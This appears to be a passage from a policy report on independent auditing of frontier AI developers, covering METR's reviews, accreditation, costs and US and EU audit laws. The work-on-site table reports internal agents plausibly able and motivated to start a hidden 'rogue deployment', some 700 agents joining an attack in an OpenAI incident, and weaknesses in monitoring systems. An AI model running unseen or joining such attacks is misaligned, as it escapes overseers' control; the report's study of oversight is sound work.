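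A May review by METR (2026) shows how an audit differs from a second opinion. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

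METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. A reader who saw only "METR agrees" would miss that the report did not give enough evidence for its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version as a result of the review.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report drew on very different amounts of evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

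METR had much more information for the section on automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, and interviewed employees. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models.

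METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public report understated how much AI development was speeding up. Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates.

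This assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, but it covered one subject rather than the whole company.

### Work on site

METR has also tested developers' internal systems and investigated an incident. These projects mostly started from METR's own questions, but their findings can serve as evidence in an audit.

| Project | People and time | Access | Finding | Main limit |
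|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Some of the monitoring and security systems | Several previously unknown weaknesses | One person examined part of the system |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | A four-week assessment window | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and some private information | Internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" | A pilot, covering February and March |
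| The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site | Records of the agents' behaviour | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack | Investigators couldn't query the model or directly access relevant infrastructure data |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, three weeks | The internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour | Several previously unknown weaknesses | Two people tested one system |

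METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. The finding is about what the agents could plausibly have attempted, and doesn't mean METR caught any of them doing it.

The incident at OpenAI produced so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats this as a serious limitation. More time would have let people check more of the agents' work, but it would not have made up for the lack of access to the model.

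The two monitoring tests prove that weaknesses existed but don't measure how many remain. Two testers working separately could give a rough estimate. If one found ten weaknesses and the other eight, with four in common, the total would be about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20, which would leave six that neither had found. Weaknesses that are unusually hard to find would make this estimate too low.

### Who checks the auditors

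An auditor's conclusion is useful only to people who trust the auditor. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* says this trust requires impartiality, competence and professionalism. A developer's customers can't easily judge these qualities for themselves.

In other industries, an accreditation body can assess a testing laboratory against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which requires impartiality, competent staff, validated methods and estimates of measurement uncertainty. Laboratories must also monitor their results, for instance by comparing them with other laboratories' results. ISO/IEC 17020 is the equivalent standard for inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement to decide whether a product, process or site meets requirements. An evaluator running LedgerFix works much like a laboratory, while METR's team inside Anthropic works more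 like an inspector.

Neither standard was written for language models, and accreditation can't make up for a lack of good methods. An accredited laboratory could run LedgerFix flawlessly even if LedgerFix were a poor test of bookkeeping. Kim and colleagues say the processes for training and accrediting AI auditors are still in their early stages. Their own framework for examining AI systems has had only an early trial, on two systems and in interviews with six experts.

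Brundage and colleagues propose a specialised accreditation programme. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work under an accredited auditor.

Another proposal is an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created to oversee auditors after the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it would inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. One way to inspect an audit is to give another auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. To reduce the risk that the industry or one government captures the body, many board members would come from outside AI and auditing,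 and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

An overseer would also have to check how auditors protect secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. As auditors gain more access to developers' systems, they become more attractive targets.

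### Too few auditors

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. At $1 million each, $71 million would pay for at most 71 AAL-2 audits. METR also has to fund its AI capabilities research and incident investigations from the same money.

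The estimates may be too low. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment in embedded evaluation comes to at least $400 million a year for a single developer. Accenture's work may be much broader than an AAL-2 audit, but the gap suggests that nobody yet knows how much thorough scrutiny costs.

Finding enough qualified people for an audit may be harder than funding it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

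Six people can't cover a whole company, as Krell rightly says, but they can examine a few well-chosen claims, provided the report states what they left out. More evaluators may join them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and having a lead auditor hire specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

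### Keeping audits from becoming box-ticking

Critics of audits worry that companies will learn to satisfy the criteria without becoming safer. METR's May review shows how this could happen. An auditor using a checklist would have marked "yes" for whether Anthropic had surveyed its staff, although the survey was weak evidence. Written standards also take years to change, while AI models change within months. Kim and colleagues cite research that found AI audits rarely hold anyone to account, partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation behind it.

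Brundage and colleagues accept that box-ticking is a danger. Their main remedy is to define an audit's goals in general terms and let the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests, keep some of them secret and widen the scope if they found something unexpected. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the model, its safeguards or its use changed materially, so a developer could not keep advertising an outdated audit.

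If auditors can choose their own methods, a developer can look for an auditor whose methods are lenient, and readers will find it harder to compare two companies' audits. Assigning auditors independently and back-checking their work, as in Gujarat, would reduce the risk of developers choosing lenient auditors.

A rigorous audit can still change nothing if the developer ignores it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that one senior employee be accountable for the response, that serious unresolved concerns go to the board, and that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. Evaluators would list outstanding recommendations in public reports at least every three months. If the same weakness appeared in several consecutive reports, readers would know that the developer had been told about it and had not fixed it.

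## What laws and public commitments require

Most of the outside evaluations and audits described so far happened because a developer agreed to them. Of the instruments in the table, only the EU's code of practice already calls for outside testing and is backed by law. In 2028, Illinois will become the first US state to require independent audits.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Must an outsider evaluate or audit? | What makes the outsider independent | What becomes public | Who enforces it | From when |
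|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, usually those that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train | Not expressly | No rule of its own | Documentation goes mainly to regulators | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, with two exceptions | Freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce a risk | The AI Office, through the Act | August 2025 |
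| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | No financial interest in each other; fee can't depend on the result | A summary and a redacted audit report | State attorney general | Mostly January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers, as in Illinois | No | No rule | Safety framework and transparency reports | State attorney general | January 2026 |
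| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply for state designation | No | State criteria, due by May 2027 | The criteria | Government Operations Agency | January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | State standards, still to come | A registry of auditors | Government Operations Agency | Key work due by December 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, as in Illinois | No | No rule | Safety framework and transparency reports | State attorney general | January 2027 |
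| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers of the most advanced models | Yes, if it passes | A federal licence that the government can revoke | Information about models | Federal government | Not law |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Yes, but only as a promise | No binding rule | No binding rule | Nobody | September 2026 |

For now, American customers can demand little more than documents from AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois version requires a developer releasing a new model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part in them. A developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy this rule by reporting that it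 used none.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, and to reduce that risk. The Code of Practice explains in more detail how to do this. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Code isn't legally binding, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until technical standards are ready. Developers that don't sign the Code have to show compliance in some other way.

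Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full risk assessment.
- The developer looked for a qualified evaluator early on and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

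The first exception spares developers from repeating every test after a small update, and the second prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases. But a developer using the first exception relies partly on its own results, which an outsider would otherwise have checked. Anyone checking compliance should therefore ask which exception the developer used and what evidence it has.

The second exception depends on which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on both. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its report on the workshop in October and warned that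 its views may change, so developers can't yet treat the scoring system as settled.

A score works better than a yes-or-no test because almost every evaluator has some tie to a developer. Its value will depend on how the Office combines the marks for skill and independence. If high marks for skill could make up for low marks for independence, a very capable evaluator that the developer controls might still pass.

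### What the Illinois auditor checks

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's audit duty has no equivalent in California or New York law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates wanted one in both states, but that it was dropped during drafting.

The engrossed bill, a version from before the governor signed it in July 2026, shows how the audit would work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor every year and gives it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports:

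- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material departures from the rules, with the reasons for them;
- how good the developer's internal controls are;
- who did the audit, with what methods and conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

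This audit checks compliance, which is different from checking the developer's scores. The law requires a developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Suppose the framework for Model M promises a cyber test before each release, with extra safeguards if the model scores above 70%, a threshold the developer chose. Model M scores 62%. The auditor can confirm that the test took place, that the score was 62% and that the right managers approved the release. All of this could be true even if the test harness allowed the model only ten turns and a better harness would have produced a score of 75%.

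Under the engrossed bill, an auditor could also ask whether the 62% was misleading, because the same part of the bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the bill doesn't require the auditor to rerun any test. It also doesn't specify an assurance level, so readers will have to find out how much work the auditor did to support the words "substantially complied".

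An institute that only reruns the test can confirm the developer's score of 62%, but it will not learn whether the developer acted on the result.

The bill's independence rules are fairly weak. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. The bill requires disclosure of other conflicts but doesn't ban them. AEF-1 at least bars evaluators who own shares in the developer.

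Latham & Watkins says the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit might be no higher than the cost of the audit. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine does. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits.

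### California's registry and its verifiers

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. This is explicit in the text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In setting its criteria, the state must consider whether a verifier has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. Verifiers may charge that company market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The state must also write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's designation.

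A registry entry shows who an auditor is and that the auditor met the conditions for joining, but not that any particular audit was good. Designation under SB 813 should be better evidence of quality, because the applicant has to show expertise and explain its methods. Still, the audits SB 813 defines examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which could have come closer to testing the model itself.

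An executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom moved California's deadline for writing the criteria for verifiers from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). As of December 2026, therefore, no evaluator can truthfully claim to hold California's designation.

### What California's experts recommended

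In the same order, Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should go further. One option was to make leading developers embed a verification organisation in their labs, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The governor released the recommendations on 18 November. His announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), calls for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or lack technical skill. Neither account mentions a recommendation to embed evaluators.

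The experts also suggested that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they will be invited back. Having officials assign the work, which resembles the random assignment in Gujarat, would deal with that pressure.

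These are only recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down. He doesn't mention auditors in his statement as CalMatters quotes it.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would set national requirements for developers of advanced AI that vary with the developer's size and include independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, says the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved poor.

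The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. By early December there was no sign of a hearing or a vote. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again, and Democrats will then control the committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

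The office of Lori Trahan, another sponsor, told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it passed in that form before 2028, federal audits could replace the Illinois audits before any of those had taken place.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump, but it has no legal force. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A customer or journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor will examine and whether the report will be public. The company can decline to answer without breaking any law, but a false claim to have passed an audit could breach consumer protection rules.

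### The case for compulsory assessment

A legal duty to undergo outside testing would apply to every large developer, including those that would never volunteer. It would also protect careful developers from rivals that save time and money by skipping the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that a company's own reviewers lack.

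A legal duty to have models evaluated could also ease evaluators' fear of losing access, provided someone other than the developer picks them. A developer that picks its own evaluator could meet the duty and still replace one that criticised it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that strong legal requirements can prevent testing done just for show.

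Even if the law does not require developers to hire an evaluator, it could protect people who test models uninvited. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive, a 2025 expert report for California called outside risk assessments "essential" and recommended legal safe harbours for evaluators, like those for security researchers.

### The main objections

Cost is a weak objection for the companies these laws cover, since a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. A shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. MultiState notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half from the law's passage to build expertise. If good auditors are still scarce by then, developers will have to hire weak ones.

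Companies could also capture compulsory audits, because they would be the auditors' customers. Fathom favour a competitive market in which verifiers are held accountable for real-world results. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence and its customers for years before anything went wrong. Back-checks like Gujarat's could expose the leniency sooner. Companies can also influence the standards. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, who understand the technology but have a stake in the rules.

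Some critics think it is too early to set standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required today's benchmarks could leave companies passing outdated tests. Legislators have mostly avoided this by not specifying methods, but that leaves auditors little to measure developers against. Illinois's engrossed bill tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards or practices exist for AI safety. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center warned in the Jefferson Public Radio story that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

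An official assessment may also protect companies more than the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose audit requirement appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Companies would gain more from passing an audit if it gave them legal immunity. According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version of the bill might have shielded developers of certified models from liability. The signed law instead makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

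The laws' narrow scope supports the same objection. The three state laws on developers concentrate on catastrophic risks, and California's experts also left out discrimination, job loss and harm to children. Some of those experts argue that training auditors to look for catastrophic risks will make it easier to check for other harms later. Some skills, such as tracing a score back to its logs, would carry over. But people rejected by a biased hiring tool would not benefit until legislators extended the duty to cover such tools.
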